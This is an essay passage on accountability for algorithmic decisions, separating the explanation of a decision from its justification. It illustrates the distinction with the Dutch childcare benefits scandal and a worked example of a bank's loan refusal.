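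Two later studies suggest that people want different things from an institution at once. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people a loan scenario. Explanations made them feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight had any effect. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about an employment-prediction system and a health-monitoring system. Participants who saw a high risk asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw a low risk asked more about how it worked. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a purely technical explanation is least useful to the people with the most to lose.

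These studies don't settle what institutions owe people. People may not ask for an explanation because they don't suspect an error, and they may be satisfied with a justification that is false. The studies are more useful for deciding what a bank should put first in a letter than for deciding what it may leave out.

### Disclosing the norms behind a system

In a position paper, Kolářová and Schmude argue that institutions should disclose the norms and values that guide a system's use. People tend to treat automated systems as if they had purposes, and to attribute to them the intentions of the institutions that run them. They therefore want to know what the system is for and whom it benefits, which they can't learn from a list of input weights. Kolářová and Schmude also predict, but have not shown, that having to state these aims would make developers and officials think harder about them.

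Under one proposal, justifications should state values openly, give more than one point of view, invite challenge, and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader. The example used is a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work, until the authorities stopped it in 2020. One sample sheet gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm someone. Another lists the ethical principles the institution said had guided the design.

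An institution could fill in the second sheet with admirable principles that its system violates, so Kolářová and Schmude suggest a further sheet on whether the system meets its principles in practice. They also accept that a justification without evidence from an explanation can be written to please its readers. If an institution says that its algorithm ignores race but a decision looks racially biased, the person affected should be able to trigger a review, and the stated norm gives them a specific claim to test.

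Institutions can go further than disclosure by involving people in the design of the system. Kolářová and Schmude describe a project by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which community members helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food, choosing how much weight to give to values such as access to food, income and travel time. Afterwards, the members were more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation to someone else. A bank could ask a panel of borrowers whether 60% is the right limit before adopting it, since it could hardly have each applicant vote.

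### Who should give each account

The developers of a credit model can explain how it turns an applicant's file into a score, but they aren't in a position to say why the bank should refuse people at 0.60, because they don't set its lending policy. If the bank bought the model, it may be able to defend its policy but not explain the score. Treating explanation and justification as a single duty lets the bank present the developers' technical report as a defence of its policy, and lets the developers assume that the bank has dealt with the ethics.

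Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that an institution's primary duty is to justify its choices, including its commercial or policy aims as well as the algorithm. Like Binns, they define accountability in terms of justification, and they value explanations as a means to justification. They want institutions to answer to regulators, who have expertise and can demand information, as well as to isolated individuals.

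The two duties also arise at different times. A bank can justify a lending system before it refuses anyone, but it can explain a refusal only afterwards. *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) proposes that the law treat some AI systems as unlawful by default. Before using one, a company would have to show that it was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its purposes were legitimate. Bad rules could then be found before they harmed anyone. But a system can pass such a test and still make mistakes later, when the economy changes or someone enters the wrong record, so approval in advance can't replace explaining a decision to the person affected.

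| Account | Who should give it | When | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model works in general | Its developers | Before use and after each change | Engineers and statisticians |
| Why the institution uses this system and this rule | The body that adopted them | Before use, and again once results are known | Regulators, specialists in the field, elected representatives and the people affected |
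| How one decision came about | The institution, with the developers' help | After the decision | The person affected, for the facts; engineers, for the model |
| Why that decision was right | The institution | With the decision, and in reply to any objection | An independent reviewer or a court |

The checks need different experts because a statistician can show that a model's errors fall mostly on one group but has no special authority on whether this is acceptable. Pamuk describes a case in which the question of acceptability went largely unanswered. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county has been unusually open, publishing much of its data and commissioning outside evaluations. Researchers have still reached conflicting conclusions about racial bias, and Pamuk objects that officials have not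 publicly defended the system's trade-offs to the families it affects.

Dividing the work creates a risk that everyone will say somebody else is responsible. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a shortage. On Kiener's account, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. A careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck isn't to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Similarly, engineers, testers and managers may all have to answer for one harmful output. The person harmed still needs one of them to reply, so an institution should name a contact in advance and have the contact collect answers from the rest.

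### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. In 2013 the authority began using a model that gave benefit claims a risk score. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an official reviewed the high-scoring claims by hand but received no information about why the model had flagged them. The model used nationality as an input, which the Dutch data protection authority later found to be unlawful and discriminatory.

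The rule for recovering money was a separate fault. If parents couldn't account for a small part of their childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, a family that received 10,000 euros but couldn't prove it had paid 200 euros of its own share could owe the full 10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

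Explaining the risk scores would have exposed the use of nationality, but it would not have changed the recovery rule. That rule also hurt parents whom the model never selected, since the accusations began years before the authority introduced the model. To challenge the rule, someone had to ask why a family should lose everything over a missing receipt, and the officials who applied the rule had to answer. A fairer rule would have reduced the damage, but the authority would still have investigated some families because of their nationality.

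Confusing the two questions made both faults harder to see. A parent who asked "Why me?" could be told about a missing document and take that as the explanation, though it was only a legal ground for demanding money and not the reason the authority had picked out that family. Officials could see from a high score that the model had rated a claim as unusual, but they had no way to tell whether there was good reason for suspicion, so they could mistake an unexplained flag for grounds.

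A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. By then the people who had to answer for what happened included ministers, officials, members of parliament who had passed the law, and judges who had upheld it. Explaining the model alone would not have been enough to identify them all.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

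Vredenburgh presents the objection from cost as a dilemma. Short, general explanations are cheap but may be useless to the person who gets them, while detailed, personal ones are useful but expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and that people have free access to experts who can apply those terms to their case. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices that read "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could have called a caseworker and learned that they had missed a signature.

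Some costs are lower than they seem. A bank only has to write the defence of its cut-off once. If the work costs 50,000 euros and the bank decides 10,000 applications under the policy, that is 5 euros per application. Running the model again without the defaults costs very little. Reviewing individual objections is the expensive part, and it is reasonable to spend more on them when the stakes are higher. Vredenburgh concludes that an institution should not use a system that distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to if the system is too complex for people to learn how to comply with its rules.

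A lender may have a legitimate interest in hiding its model's exact weights from competitors, but that gives it no reason to hide why it considers a 60% risk too high. When the details are sensitive, Lazar suggests that institutions explain them to the public's representatives rather than to the public directly. For example, an army should keep its AI's method of selecting targets secret from its enemies but explain it, in a secure setting, to the civilians who oversee the army.

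People who know the rules may game them, changing their behaviour just to get a better score. This does little harm when a rule measures what the institution cares about. If applicants learn that missed payments count against them and start paying on time, the bank gets more reliable borrowers. Gaming does more harm when the model relies on a proxy. If a lender gives better scores to people who apply from an expensive phone, applicants who find out can borrow one without becoming any more likely to repay. Vredenburgh therefore recommends telling people what generally causes good outcomes rather than which proxies the model uses. That is sensible advice, but it would conceal the phone rule from someone who wanted to object to it, so at least an auditor has to know the rule. The case for keeping the triggers confidential and defending the system's aims and error rates in public is stronger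 in fraud detection, where some people actively try to evade the rules.

### Assessing the applicant's refusal

The first step is to establish what produced the refusal. The two recorded defaults and the low income outweighed the stable job and raised the score to 0.80, above the limit of 0.60, so the bank's software rejected the application. An account that began with the score would leave out the people who contributed. A credit bureau supplied the record of defaults, developers chose the training data, and managers set the limit.

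The bank next tests whether that account is faithful. It runs the model again without the defaults and gets 0.55, so the defaults made the difference between a loan and a refusal. It then varies the inputs that the letter didn't mention. If a different postcode brought the score down to 0.58, the letter would have omitted something that also decided the outcome. But if the postcode and the other inputs barely matter, and an outside statistician gets the same results, the bank has a good explanation.

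Third, the bank has to state its standard, which is to refuse loans likely to do the borrower more harm than good. The law adds requirements, including accurate data and no unlawful discrimination. To defend a 60% cutoff, the bank needs evidence about how much borrowers gain from loans they repay and lose from loans they don't. If its defence fails, it can't just argue instead that the loan would have been unprofitable. That would be a new ground for refusal, and the bank would have to decide the application again.

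The bank has explained the refusal, but to justify it, the bank must check three things that the explanation didn't establish. First, it must confirm that the defaults belong to this applicant and not to a namesake. Second, it must check what risk of default a score of 0.80 corresponds to. If the developers added extra defaulters to the training data and never corrected for them, the applicant's real risk could be only 40%. A 60% risk could then correspond to a score of 0.90, and the bank should have approved the loan. Third, someone must consider the illness. If the defaults are the applicant's own, the scores are accurate, and borrowers with a similar history still default about 70% of the time, the refusal meets the bank's standard.

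The last step is to settle who is responsible for each part of the decision. The credit bureau is responsible for the record of defaults, the developers for the accuracy of the scores, and the managers for the limit. But the applicant asked the bank for a loan, and the bank chose the bureau, the model and the limit. The bank therefore owes the applicant a single reply that covers the record, the scores and the limit, and a new decision if any of them turns out to be wrong.
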